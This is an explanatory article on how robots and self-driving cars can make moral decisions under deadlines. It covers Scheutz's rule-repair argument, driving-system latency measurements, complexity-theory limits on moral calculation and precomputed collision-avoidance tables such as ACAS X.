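# Moral decisions by robots under time pressure and in unforeseen situations

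## Why a robot may have to act before it has worked out what is right

Machine ethics studies how machines can take moral considerations into account when they make decisions. Much of the research is about which ethical theory should guide a robot, such as one based on consequences or one based on duties. Robots that move among people raise a further problem, because their surroundings keep changing while they compute. A self-driving car may have less than a second to respond to a child in the road. It may also meet a situation that its designers never thought of, so none of its instructions cover it.

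The computer scientist Matthias Scheutz raised this problem in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*. Even if a robot had some way to score its options by their moral value, it might not finish the calculation in a reasonable time when an unexpected event calls for immediate action. Computing the answers beforehand would avoid the delay, but Scheutz argued that this works only in limited domains. It fails in an open world, where objects, people and events can appear that the designers did not list.

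### Repairing a robot's decision rules

Scheutz arrived at the challenge by trying to fix a very simple robot that follows rules of the form "in situation S, do action A". An example from the chapter shows how such rules fail. A boy chasing his ball runs right in front of a self-driving car on a busy street. Suppose the car's rule for a blocked lane is to swerve.

Swerving is wrong if it would hit somebody else, so the engineers add a list of forbidden actions and a check that stops the car from performing them. The car may then do nothing and drive on into the boy. If the engineers forbid inaction too, the car has to do something else, such as brake, but that may also be forbidden. A more general fix is to have the robot choose the best available action that is not forbidden. This works until every available action is forbidden. If it is too late for braking to save the boy, and there is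 a person in the parked car at the roadside, driving on, braking and swerving all hurt someone. The rule then selects no action, and the car drives on by default, although driving on was forbidden.

The robot could then fall back on its ordinary utility function, which scores outcomes by how well they serve its task. But those scores may reflect delay, energy use and repair bills, so the highest-scoring outcome is not necessarily the least harmful one. Scheutz, citing the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, also objects on principle that rights trump utility, so a violation of someone's right to life should not be counted as one more loss in the total.

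What remains is an overhaul. The engineers write a moral utility function, which scores outcomes by their moral value, such as harm to people, and not only by task success or cost. The robot then picks the action with the highest expected utility: the value of each possible outcome of the action, weighted by its probability and summed. For an action *a* in a state *s*, with outcomes *o*:

EU(*a*, *s*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*, *s*) × U(*o*)

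A state describes the situation at one moment in the terms of the robot's model. Here it would include the positions and speeds of the car and the boy, and whether anyone is in the parked car.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a serious injury scores −1,000, a wrecked wing −10 and an emergency stop −1. Braking late leaves a 30% chance of seriously injuring the boy, so it scores −301. Swerving spares the boy, but it wrecks the wing and seriously injures anyone in the parked car. If *p* is the probability that the parked car is occupied, swerving scores −1,000*p* − 10, which is better than braking when *p* is below about 0.29. Without the injury term, braking scores −1 and swerving scores −10, so braking is always preferred, whatever happens to the boy.

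The car, however, has no value for *p*. Scheutz asks what a robot should do when the expected harm is unknown, and how much it should find out before it acts. Finding out can itself endanger people. In another of the chapter's examples, a military transport robot carrying wounded soldiers would have to detour through enemy territory to learn whether it could rescue one more. Combining moral considerations with practical ones, such as energy use, causes further difficulty. Two robots with identical moral scores but different energy use might treat a badly wounded person differently, one carrying the person to hospital and the other calling for help and waiting. Intuitively, energy use should not decide that. But then the weight given to energy has to depend on how morally serious the situation is, which the moral utility function was already supposed to determine.

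Scheutz brings in time only at this point. If the robot cannot finish its calculations before it must act, engineers might give it a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state in a model. A policy stored in full is a lookup table, which the robot can read almost instantly, but the table covers only states that the model can express. Dennis and Slavkovik (2018) reach a similar conclusion from a preference for caution. They think it is clearly better to fix a machine's moral choices at design time, because engineers can then evaluate them and give assurances. They add that explicit moral reasoning by the machine is the only option when the setting is unpredictable or too complex.

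Some steps in this argument are weaker than others. An engineer could solve the problem of having no permitted action by ranking forbidden actions by seriousness, although such a ranking is already partway to a moral utility function. Scheutz also raises the point about time as a question, without estimating how long the calculation would take; results from complexity theory support a more rigorous version of the point. Even so, the overhaul had not happened some years later, when Scheutz (2017), in *The Case for Explicit Ethical Agents*, found no cognitive architecture (a general design for a machine's perception, reasoning and action) with even rudimentary moral competence.

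### How long the car has

If the car is travelling at 13.4 m/s (30 mph) and hard braking on a dry road slows it by 8 m/s every second, it needs 13.4² / (2 × 8) = 11.2 m to stop once the brakes grip (the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration). If the boy is 20 m ahead, that leaves 8.8 m, which the car covers in about 0.65 s. In that time the sensors have to register the boy, the software has to recognise him and choose an action, and the brakes have to start gripping. Each further 0.1 s of delay adds 1.34 m to the stopping distance.

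A deadline is the last moment at which a decision can still change the outcome. The deadline for stopping short of the boy is 0.65 s. *Cloud Is Closer Than It Appears* (2026), a study of real-time computing that includes a braking application, defines its time budget in the same way. The budget starts when the obstacle physically appears, rather than when the software detects it, and varies with speed and braking capability.

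Braking after the deadline can still reduce the harm, but less so the longer the car waits. If it starts braking 0.1 s too late, it hits the boy at about 4.6 m/s (10 mph), and if it starts 0.5 s too late, it hits him at about 10.4 m/s (23 mph). Until the deadline, the car can brake without hurting anyone, so it has no harms to weigh. After that, every option carries some risk of injury, and the car has to compare the risk to the boy with the risk to the person in the parked car. A car that used up its 0.65 s weighing harms could therefore create the dilemma it was trying to resolve.

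Existing systems fit this budget only some of the time. In *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems*, He and Shi (2025) timed a full-size self-driving vehicle running Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. It took 522 ms on average to get from perception to decision, not counting the brakes, which leaves about 130 ms of the budget. But one decision in twenty took 789 ms or more, and one in a hundred took at least 1,037 ms. With a delay of 1,037 ms, the car in the example would hit the boy at about 9 m/s even if its brakes gripped instantly. None of this time was spent on moral evaluation. Passing data between programs took 369 ms of the average, and He and Shi estimate that a faster way of doing this would cut the total to 290 ms.

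Other systems are quicker. *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026) gives 277 ms for one autonomous racing car, against 600 to 700 ms for a typical human driver, who would be right at the limit here. Heavier models use up the spare time again. In *SWIFT*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) give 340 to 790 ms per decision for the stronger driving planners that also model how the scene will develop.

A small extra delay can do a lot of damage. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) added artificial delay to simulated cars. The cars completed at least 91% of their routes with up to 100 ms added, but at most 8% with 200 ms. A moral calculation that takes a fifth of a second could therefore do more harm than it prevents, at least if engineers did not design the system to handle the delay.

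A crash in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026 was close to the textbook case. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) is a preliminary account by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. It reports that a driverless Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone when a nine-year-old girl hurried into the road from between two stopped vehicles. The car braked but hit her, and she reported minor injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) puts the impact speed below 6 mph and estimates, from the company's own model, that a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB's account gives no impact speed.

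In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, asks instead whether the car had shown appropriate caution so close to a school at drop-off time. Kuipers (2016) had already argued for this focus in *Human-like Morality and Ethics for Robots*. Kuipers calls it "the wrong question" to ask how a car should weigh a child against its passengers once it is too late to stop, because by then there is no right answer. The car should already have slowed down where it could not see. At 17 mph, the car in the example needs only 3.6 m to stop, so it can wait about 2.2 s, rather than 0.65 s, before braking to stop within 20 m. Earlier caution makes such emergencies rarer and less severe, but Kuipers accepts that no feasible way of driving rules them out.

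### Three shortages

*Feats without Heroes* (2016), by Scheutz and Thomas Arnold, describes the hard cases as having "severe limits on information, time, and resources". A robot can lack time to compute, information about outcomes, or a model that includes the relevant things. These limits are easy to confuse, but a remedy for one may not help with the others.

A car might have every relevant fact but still need two seconds to compare its options, in which case faster chips or methods that need less computation would help. This shortage of computing time is extreme for general-purpose AI models. *RT-Safe* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that take in images and text by having them steer a robot along the pavements of a simulated city. The models' average time per decision ranged from 4.9 to 40.4 s. On the most crowded streets, the robot had 3.3 collisions per run when the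 simulator froze the world during each decision, and 40.7 when the world kept moving. (The simulator can count one long contact as several collisions.) About 84% of the collisions happened while the model was still deciding. Increasing the models' reasoning effort raised the number of collisions per run to 62.0. This problem does not show up in some tests of moral judgement. *ABHBench* (2026), for example, takes its moral choices from a video game with countdown timers, but stops the clock because most current models cannot answer within the few seconds allowed.

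When the car has no value for *p*, it lacks information about outcomes. Extra computing will not reveal whether someone is in the parked car, though a clear view through its window would. Scheutz and Arnold doubt that better information-gathering can settle such cases in general, which is part of their reason for turning to norms.

The gap in the model is the hardest for the robot itself to notice. Scheutz imagines a cat sitting on a stopped robot vacuum cleaner. When the vacuum starts up, the frightened cat jumps off and sprains its ankle. If the vacuum's model contains walls, furniture and battery charge but no animals, an hour of computing would not help, because the model cannot represent the outcome "the cat gets hurt". The vacuum will not learn from the accident either, since it never registers the harm. A lookup table fails in an open world for the same reason, and so does a fast calculation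 that uses the same model.

Experiments that pause the world while a model decides give a rough idea of how many failures are due to time pressure alone. In the trials that Xu and colleagues ran on crowded streets, the share of runs that reached the destination without a safety event fell from 19.8% with the world paused to 0.7% once it moved. About 80% of runs therefore fell short even without time pressure. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) cites a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 23 of 54 tasks involving motion with the world paused and 17 in real time. It solved six fewer tasks under time pressure, but failed 31 even with the world paused, whether because it lacked information, an adequate model or skill.

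The remedies also conflict, because looking and computing with a richer model both take time. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, treat this as a trade-off that any finite agent faces between how many beings it counts as morally relevant and how thoroughly it works out the ways they affect one another. A car that considers everyone on the street can think less about each of them in the 0.65 s it has.

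### Seven proposals

Researchers have proposed seven main ways for a robot to act well under these shortages. They overlap, and a working robot could combine several.

- Engineers should work the decisions out in advance, so that the robot only has to look up or quickly evaluate an answer.
- The robot should calculate consequences on the spot, by simulating a few possible actions a short way ahead and comparing the harm they would do.
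- It should think only as long as thinking pays, and act on its best answer so far once further computing would cost more than it gains.
- When time is short, norms should decide: statements that an action or state is obligatory, permitted or forbidden in a given context.
- When events overtake the robot's plan, it should build a new one during operation, with whatever it has just learned about the situation.
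- A fast reactive layer should handle the emergency while a slower reasoning process supervises it, corrects it or prepares it for the next one.
- A robot that cannot decide well in time should stop, hand the decision to a person, or stay out of such situations to begin with.

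## The case that a full moral calculation cannot be finished

Most of these proposals are needed only if no computer, however fast, can work out the expected utility of everything a car might do within 0.65 s. The main argument that none can comes from computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) applies it to three families of moral theory: consequentialism, which judges actions by their outcomes; deontology, which judges them by rules and duties; and virtue ethics, which stresses character and learning. Stenseke found that most of the problems these theories pose are intractable, meaning that every known method becomes impractically slow as the problem grows, and concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible".

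### How the work grows

Complexity theorists count steps rather than seconds, because a faster computer finishes each step sooner but still needs the same number of them. If the number of steps grows like *n*, *n*² or *n*³, where *n* is the size of the problem, the growth is polynomial, and theorists call the problem tractable. If it grows like 2ⁿ, the growth is exponential, and each added item doubles the number of steps.

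Stenseke starts with an artificially easy problem. The robot has an "oracle" that returns the moral value of any action's outcome in one step, so it never has to predict anything. If it may perform only one of *n* actions, it consults the oracle *n* times and chooses the action with the highest value.

A full moral calculation becomes difficult when the robot can combine actions, because the value of a combination may differ from the sum of the values of its actions. Braking and swerving may each be safe, for example, but doing both at once may send the car into a skid. The robot therefore has to evaluate each combination separately. If it has *n* possible actions and combines at most two, the number of evaluations grows with the square of *n*, which is still manageable. If it can combine any number of actions, the number is 2ⁿ − 1. If the order of the actions also matters, the number grows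 like the factorial *n*!, which is *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1. With four actions, that makes 15 evaluations if order does not matter and 64 if it does.

The table extends these counts to ten actions. The last two columns use invented speeds to show how many actions the car could consider in 0.65 s.

| What the robot may do | Evaluations for 4 actions | Evaluations for 10 actions | Limit at 1 millisecond per evaluation | Limit at 1 microsecond per evaluation |
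|---|---|---|---|---|
| One action | 4 | 10 | 650 actions | 650,000 actions |
| Up to two actions, in order | 16 | 100 | 25 actions | 806 actions |
| Any number of actions, order ignored | 15 | 1,023 | 9 actions | 19 actions |
| Any number of actions, in order | 64 | 9,864,100 | 5 actions | 8 actions |

A computer that is a thousand times faster lets the car consider a thousand times as many actions if it picks only one of them, but only raises the number from five to eight if it has to compare ordered plans of any length. Even these figures assume that the car never repeats an action and that nothing around it changes while it computes.

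NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where anyone with the right evidence can quickly confirm a "yes", even if finding that evidence is slow. A completed sudoku, for example, is easy to check but may have been hard to fill in. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP, so a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Stenseke assumes, as most computer scientists do, that no such method exists.

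PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of these, and they include many general planning problems. One reason planning can be hard is that the solution can be enormous. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves, so a problem that is short to describe can require a plan that takes too long to write down.

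### Predicting the outcomes

Real robots have no oracle, so the car in the earlier example has to estimate the probability that somebody is in the parked car. That probability may depend on the time of day, the kind of street and many other things. A standard way to represent such dependencies is a Bayesian network, a diagram of which events influence which, with probabilities attached. Stenseke gives the example of a network for a runaway trolley, with eight yes-or-no variables that include whether it is a public holiday, whether the train operators are stressed and whether somebody pulls a lever.

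Eight such variables have 256 possible combinations, and forty have more than a trillion. If the forty variables form a chain, in which each influences only the next, a program can work along the chain in about 40 × 2² = 160 steps. If many of them influence one another, no such shortcut exists in general, and calculating an exact probability is NP-hard. Guaranteeing a good approximation is NP-hard too. One known method gives good approximations in polynomial time, but only if the network contains no extreme probabilities, such as values near zero. This restriction is a problem for a robot because its worst possible outcomes may also be its rarest.

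A robot also sees only part of its surroundings, and it has to choose several actions in a row as new observations arrive. Finding the best way to do this is PSPACE-complete if the number of steps is fixed. If there is no limit, the problem is undecidable, which means no algorithm can solve every case, however long it runs.

Having to predict other people makes the calculation harder still. Pedestrians choose their next step based on what they expect a car to do, which depends on what they think the car predicts they will do. Programs that model this regress usually stop at a fixed depth. Even then, a robot that considers four models of the other person at each of four levels has to solve 256 planning problems, each of which is PSPACE-complete by itself.

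The same growth occurs in actual systems. The planner in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) handles uncertainty about both outcomes and which moral theory is correct. It compares the moral arguments for different policies. A single policy can lead to exponentially many histories, so its designers expect the planner to need exponential time and memory.

### Checking a plan against a moral principle

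The difficulty also depends on the robot's moral theory. In an early attempt to compare theories, *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations* (2005), Reynolds found hedonism easier to compute than consequentialism and deontology, which were equally hard. Brundage discussed computational limits more informally in *Limitations and risks of machine ethics* (2014).

In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) proved results on the more precise question of how hard it is to check whether a finished plan is permissible under a given principle. They published a journal version in 2020. In their model, every action and every fact about the world has a negative, zero or positive moral value. They tried the principles on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a lever to divert it onto a track where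 it will kill one.

| Principle | A plan is permissible if | Difficulty of checking | Pulling the lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | none of its actions is bad in itself | linear | permitted |
| Do no harm | leaving out some of its actions would not prevent any of the final harm | co-NP-complete | forbidden |
| Double effect | its actions are not bad in themselves, its aims are good, harm is not a means to them, and the good outweighs the harm | co-NP-complete | permitted |
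| Utilitarianism | no other reachable outcome is better | PSPACE-complete | permitted, and doing nothing is forbidden |
| Asimov's first law of robotics | no other plan would prevent any of the final harm | PSPACE-complete | forbidden, like every other option |

The co-NP-complete problems are the counterparts of the hardest problems in NP. A "no" is quick to confirm, but ruling out every reason for a "no" can take exponential time. The do-no-harm principle shows why. Suppose a warehouse robot leaves a pallet in front of a fire exit and then stacks boxes there too. If it had skipped only one of these actions, the exit would still be blocked, so neither action alone seems to have caused the harm. The exit would have stayed clear only if the robot had skipped both. The check therefore has to cover sets of actions, and a plan with 20 actions has about a million such sets.

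Utilitarianism is harder still because the check has to consider what other plans could achieve. The proof by Lindner and colleagues works roughly like this. Suppose a robot has delivered a parcel of medicine, worth one point, and a second parcel, also worth one point, is behind shelves that the robot would have to move in the right order. Stopping after the first parcel is permissible only if the robot cannot reach the second. A fast method for checking permissibility would therefore also be a fast method for telling whether any given planning puzzle has a solution, which is a PSPACE-complete problem.

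Reynolds found deontology as hard as consequentialism, whereas Lindner and colleagues found it far easier. In *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, Stenseke and Balkenius (2022) take this conflict as a sign of how poorly researchers understand the subject. The results probably differ partly because Lindner and colleagues supply a moral value for every action in advance. Somebody has already decided that pushing a man off a bridge is bad, so their deontological robot only has to read the label. Their analysis does not count the work of deciding that, or of recognising that a particular movement of the robot's arm amounts to pushing.

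### What rules save

Stenseke and Balkenius also measured how much computation a program can save by following rules. They simulated ten situations, each with several possible actions whose moral values ranged from −40 to +40. Three programs that did not know these values at the start made 300 decisions each. The first tried every action once, then searched all the recorded values for the best action each time a situation came up. The second took the first action it knew to have a good enough result, which was faster but gave only satisfactory results. The third also tried every action once, but then stored the best action for each situation as a rule of the form "in situation X, do Y". It reached the same optimal values as the first program with a twentieth of the computation.

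These savings depend on the ten situations coming up repeatedly. The third program also had to try the actions worth −40 before it could learn to avoid them, which a car cannot do with a child in the road.

Stenseke notes that a robot with a stored rule for every possible input can act in constant time, although the rules may need a great deal of memory. This works only if the robot correctly recognises the situation a rule describes, and if the prescribed action is right every time that situation occurs. For a fast car, "do not harm others" mostly means avoiding collisions. A social robot in a classroom may be able to cause harm in endless ways, so to follow the same rule it has to make the predictions that the rule was supposed to replace.

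The Golden Rule has a similar problem. A robot that asks how it would like to be treated only has to compare each action with its own preferences. If it considers everyone else's preferences instead, the work is multiplied by the number of people, which is still tractable. But the robot then needs to know how each action would affect what each person wants, and this information may be harder to get than the computing time.

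Robots that reason about their rules, rather than just apply them, face intractability again. Many formal systems for reasoning about obligations build on modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility, and testing whether a statement is valid is PSPACE-complete in several standard versions of it. Stenseke cites one logic of obligations and permissions that is tractable, but it can express only fairly simple rules. Deontology therefore requires little computation when the rules are simple and the robot already knows which of them apply, but its computational advantage over consequentialism shrinks when either condition fails.

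### Calculations that might never end

Most moral calculations would finish eventually, but Passamonti (2024) argues in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* that some might never finish, and that nobody can reliably tell in advance which ones. The argument rests on the halting problem. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every possible program and input, whether that program will stop or run forever.

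Passamonti applies this to machines that learn their moral principles from data and then reason with them. In one example, a military drone is committed to destroying military targets, minimising collateral damage and respecting international law. It has locked onto an enemy base when a group of civilians, apparently human shields, gathers beside the target. The drone must now decide again, but if its calculation never ends, it carries on with the last action it chose and strikes the base without having decided to do so in the new circumstances. Passamonti argues that Turing's proof rules out a "Moral Checking Machine" that could determine beforehand whether the drone will always reach a decision, and that a machine that might fail to decide is not a moral agent.

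An obvious reply is to give the drone a timer. If it has not reached a decision after, say, 200 ms, a separate program ends the calculation and aborts the strike. Turing's proof does not rule this out, because it only excludes a checker that can tell whether any given program will stop. Engineers can still write a particular program so that it is certain to stop. Many neural networks, to which Passamonti extends the argument, perform a fixed number of operations for each input and then stop. Others can run indefinitely, but a cap on the number of steps would stop them just as a timer would.

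The drone kills the civilians because its default is to continue. Scheutz's rule-based car had the same fault, and drove on into the boy when it could not select an action. If the drone aborts by default, a calculation that never ends leads to a missed target instead.

A timer does not ensure that the answer is good. Part of Passamonti's claim about moral agency also still stands, since the engineers chose the default in advance and the drone did not weigh the new facts. That matters more for whether the drone counts as a moral agent than for whether the civilians survive. For a robot with a deadline, a calculation that finishes too late is as useless as one that never finishes, so the halting problem adds little to the worry about intractability.

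### Worst cases and ordinary ones

NP-hardness results describe the hardest cases of a problem as its size grows without limit, but a car in an emergency faces one case of limited size. Stenseke accepts that intractability may not matter in practice when there are few options. If each evaluation took a millisecond, the 64 evaluations for four actions would take 64 ms, about a tenth of the time the car has.

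The size of the problem depends partly on how engineers describe it. If the car can choose among ten steering angles and ten levels of braking every 0.1 s, it has 100⁶, or a trillion, possible sequences over 0.6 s. But most of them differ too little to matter, and many lead to nearly the same position and speed, so a planner can treat large groups of them as one. Engineers can only find out whether the planner does this fast enough by measuring its running time, because a problem's complexity class doesn't specify how many milliseconds a computation takes.

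Many hard problems have easy versions, like the network that forms a chain. For some NP-hard problems, a single feature causes the explosive growth in computing time, and large cases remain manageable if that feature stays small. The do-no-harm principle is hard to check in the worst case, but *Moral Planning* (Benninger, 2018), a student project at the University of Freiburg, develops and evaluates several ways to generate plans that satisfy it.

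Stenseke mainly analyses exact solutions because the moral theories, read strictly, require the best action, and because anyone who accepts less has to explain how far from the best is still acceptable. Nobody has a general answer to that, but particular decisions often need very little precision. In the earlier example, the car only needs to know whether the probability that the parked car is occupied is below about 0.29, the point at which swerving stops being the better choice.

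The NP-hardness results show that, if P ≠ NP as is usually assumed, no method can be exact, fast and general at once. This is a weaker conclusion than "perfect moral machines are impossible" suggests, because a robot can still act well if its engineers give up one of the three, and people have to make similar compromises. Stenseke's moral tractability thesis extends the analysis to human morality. If human moral thinking is also limited to tractable problems, that restricts what a moral theory can reasonably expect anyone to work out. Consequentialism might then be better as an ideal than as a decision procedure. In *Bounded Morality*, Kanwal, Tran and Mineault similarly treat ethical theories as efficient strategies for different demands rather than rival accounts of moral truth.

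Stenseke and Balkenius concede that the moral part of a self-driving car's computation might be trivial if the car has specialised sensors and has been trained on vast amounts of data. But that training would have to cover the situation the car faces, which is least certain in an unforeseen emergency.

The sceptics have a stronger case when they doubt any guarantee that a moral calculation will finish in time. Every decision has to meet its deadline, so a good average is not enough. Even without any moral evaluation, the vehicle that He and Shi timed sometimes took about twice its average time. A moral calculation that is quick on an empty road could slow down when a dozen people and vehicles are reacting to one another, which is also when a mistake could hurt the most people. To be sure of meeting the deadline, engineers have to limit the size of the problem in advance or use a method that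 has a usable answer ready whenever time runs out.

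## The view that decisions should be worked out in advance

Engineers can ensure that a robot meets its deadline by finishing the moral calculation before it sets out. The same idea appeared in an earlier debate about human decisions. Critics of utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most happiness, complained that people do not have time to weigh every effect of an action before acting. John Stuart Mill (1863), in *What Utilitarianism Is*, the second chapter of *Utilitarianism*, replied that there had been plenty of time, the whole past of the human species. People learned long ago that theft and murder cause misery, so nobody has to work it out again when tempted to steal. Mill compared these lessons to the Nautical Almanac, a book of tables that gives the positions of the sun, moon and stars. Sailors depend on astronomy to navigate, but "they go to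 sea with it ready calculated".

The comparison shows that the standard for judging an action is separate from the method for choosing one. Even if the best action is the one with the highest expected utility, the agent need not calculate that utility when it acts, so a lack of time is not an objection to the standard.

The comparison with a nautical almanac also assumes that the world doesn't react to what the robot does. A table of the moon's positions is still right years after printing because sailors don't affect the moon's course, but pedestrians watch the car and change their minds. Even with an almanac, astronomers calculate in advance only the part that is the same for every ship, and a sailor still has to measure the height of a star and calculate the ship's position from it.

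Mill thought people could always improve ready-made rules, and that when two rules conflicted, they should appeal directly to utility to decide between them. Rules conflict in this way when the car must harm either the boy or the person in the parked car. Engineers who want to decide such cases in advance have to work out how to resolve conflicts between rules as well as the rules themselves.

### Working backwards from the collision

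The usual tool is a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the penalty for each step. Dynamic programming then finds the best action for every state by working backwards from the end.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two aircraft are approaching each other at the same height. A collision carries a penalty of 1,000 points. An alert telling one pilot to climb carries a penalty of 10, because needless alerts disrupt flights. Without an alert, that pilot's aircraft has an 80% chance of staying level and otherwise drifts one level up or down. After an alert, it has an 80% chance of climbing one level and otherwise stays level because the pilot reacts too late.

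One step before the possible collision, doing nothing has an expected penalty of 0.8 × 1,000 = 800, and climbing has an expected penalty of 10 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 210. The program stores "climb" and 210 for that state. If the aircraft is already one level above or below the other, it can move further away for a penalty of 10.

Two steps before the collision, the program reuses these results. Doing nothing now costs 0.8 × 210 + 0.2 × 10 = 170, while climbing costs 10 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 210 = 60, so the program stores "climb" again. In general, if *V*ₜ(*s*) is the lowest expected cost from state *s* with *t* steps left, and *c*(*a*) is the cost of action *a*, then:

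*V*ₜ(*s*) = min over *a* of [ *c*(*a*) + Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × *V*ₜ₋₁(*s*′) ]

This is the expected-utility formula again, with costs in place of utilities and the later steps already solved. This greatly reduces the computation needed, because the program looks only one step ahead from each state and never lists the possible sequences of events. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes a model of two aircraft with up to 10 million states. The model allows more trajectories than there are particles in the universe, yet a desktop computer solved it in about ten minutes.

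### Aircraft that look up the answer

That model belongs to ACAS X, a family of systems that warn of impending collisions between aircraft and give instructions for avoiding them. ACAS X is probably the best working example of engineers computing life-and-death decisions in advance.

Large airliners already carry an older system, TCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend. Engineers wrote its logic by hand over many years, and *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, 2010) reported that it contained rules whose justification had been lost. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany. TCAS had told one pilot to climb, but the pilot obeyed an air traffic controller and descended. The other pilot followed TCAS and also descended. The engineers had assumed pilots would follow TCAS more reliably, and the system did not reverse its advice in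 time.

ACAS X replaces the hand-written rules with a table. Its designers assigned a large penalty to near-collisions and a small one to alerts, with further penalties for reversing an instruction or making it more drastic. These penalties amount to a small moral utility function, since somebody had to decide how many needless alerts to accept to avoid one near-collision. Over six rounds, the designers ran the table through simulated encounters and more than 100,000 recorded ones, asked experts to examine the results, and adjusted the logic. They had time for this review, which a car with 0.65 s to act does not have.

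In simulation, Kochenderfer and colleagues found that the risk of a near-collision with TCAS was 9.0% of the risk with no collision-avoidance system. With ACAS X it was 4.8%, and ACAS X issued 40% fewer alerts than TCAS. Some of its advice surprised engineers who had worked on TCAS for years. For example, when two aircraft are at nearly the same height, it can be better to wait a moment and see which one ends up higher, because an immediate instruction may need reversing.

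The version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, shows what goes into such a table. According to Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, seven variables describe an encounter:

- the distance to the other aircraft
- the direction in which it lies
- the direction in which it is heading
- the speed of the aircraft that carries the system
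- the speed of the other aircraft
- the time until the two are no longer safely apart in height
- the previous instruction

Each variable can take a limited set of values, which makes 120 million combinations. For each combination, the table holds a score for five options: no alert, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. That comes to 600 million numbers, or more than 2 GB, even after the designers shrank the original table by a factor of 180.

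Because the sensors are imperfect, it is often unclear exactly which row applies. ACAS Xu then looks up several likely rows, weights their scores by probability and adds them up. The car could do the same. If there is a 20% chance that somebody is in the parked car, swerving scores −210, the weighted average of −1,010 for an occupied car and −10 for an empty one. That is better than −301 for braking late. But the 20% still has to be estimated somehow, and this averaging gives no value to an action whose only benefit is more information.

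The table of scores took up two gigabytes, too much for certified aircraft computers, so Julian and colleagues trained neural networks to reproduce the scores in 2.4 MB. In 10 million simulated encounters, the networks had 1.45 near-collisions per 10,000 encounters, slightly fewer than the table's 1.47. The table uses the scores for the nearest situation on its grid, whereas a network's scores vary smoothly between grid points. However, the networks reversed their instructions a little more often.

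Compressing a table into a neural network gives up some of the certainty that makes the table attractive, because engineers can read every row of a table, while a network may give wrong outputs for inputs nobody has checked. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) developed a program that can prove properties of a network, such as that it always gives an alert when another aircraft is close, and applied it to 45 ACAS Xu networks. The computing time for such proofs grows exponentially with the size of the network.

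Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, tried a simpler method on two reduced versions of ACAS X. They compared the networks with the full table at every grid point and stored a correction wherever the two disagreed. The networks matched the table at 99.65% of the points in the horizontal system and 97.77% in the vertical one. With the corrections added, the systems matched it at every point and took up about 5 MB and 234 MB respectively. This guarantee does not cover states between grid points, nor does it show that the table itself is right. Christensen and colleagues also estimate that the full range of speeds and distances would need about 1.2 billion states for each part of ACAS Xu, compared with about 54,000 in their reduced version.

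NASA flew ACAS Xu successfully on an unmanned aircraft in 2014, and standards for both the airliner and the unmanned versions have existed since 2020. Adoption has been slow, so most of the evidence for ACAS X's safety still comes from simulation. The NTSB has recommended that US helicopters in the airspace around the busiest airports carry a version called ACAS Xr once its standard is published. For airliners, the ALERT Act, a bill summarised in the House Armed Services Committee's *ALERT Act Section by Section*, would set up a committee to recommend how to require ACAS X in place of TCAS.

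### Where a table runs out

Scheutz allowed that strategies computed in advance might work in limited domains, and ACAS X supports this. The sky is mostly empty, most aircraft broadcast their positions, and seven numbers describe an encounter quite well. Describing a street scene takes many more. Each additional yes-or-no feature, such as whether the parked car is occupied or the road is wet, doubles the number of rows. The following figures assume one byte per row and a computer that fills in a billion rows per second.

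| Yes-or-no features | Rows | Storage | Time to fill in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1 MB | 0.001 seconds |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | 1.1 GB | 1.1 seconds |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 1.1 TB | 18 minutes |
| 60 | about 1.2 quintillion | 1.2 million TB | 37 years |

A plain table with a decision for every combination of twenty yes-or-no features is easy to store, and one for forty features would fit on a large hard disk. A table for sixty is out of reach, and sixty features are not many for a busy street. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos acknowledge the same scaling difficulty for aircraft in *Partially-Controlled Markov Decision Processes for Collision Avoidance Systems*.

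Engineers can sometimes avoid the growth by splitting the problem. When several aircraft are nearby, ACAS Xu looks up the scores for each one separately, then adds them or uses the worst case. In a simulation that Julian and colleagues ran with ten aircraft, no two came closer than 5,564 feet. The car could score the danger to the boy and the danger to the person in the parked car separately, then add them. This works as long as each person would behave the same way without the other, which would not be true if the boy's father were about to run into the road after him.

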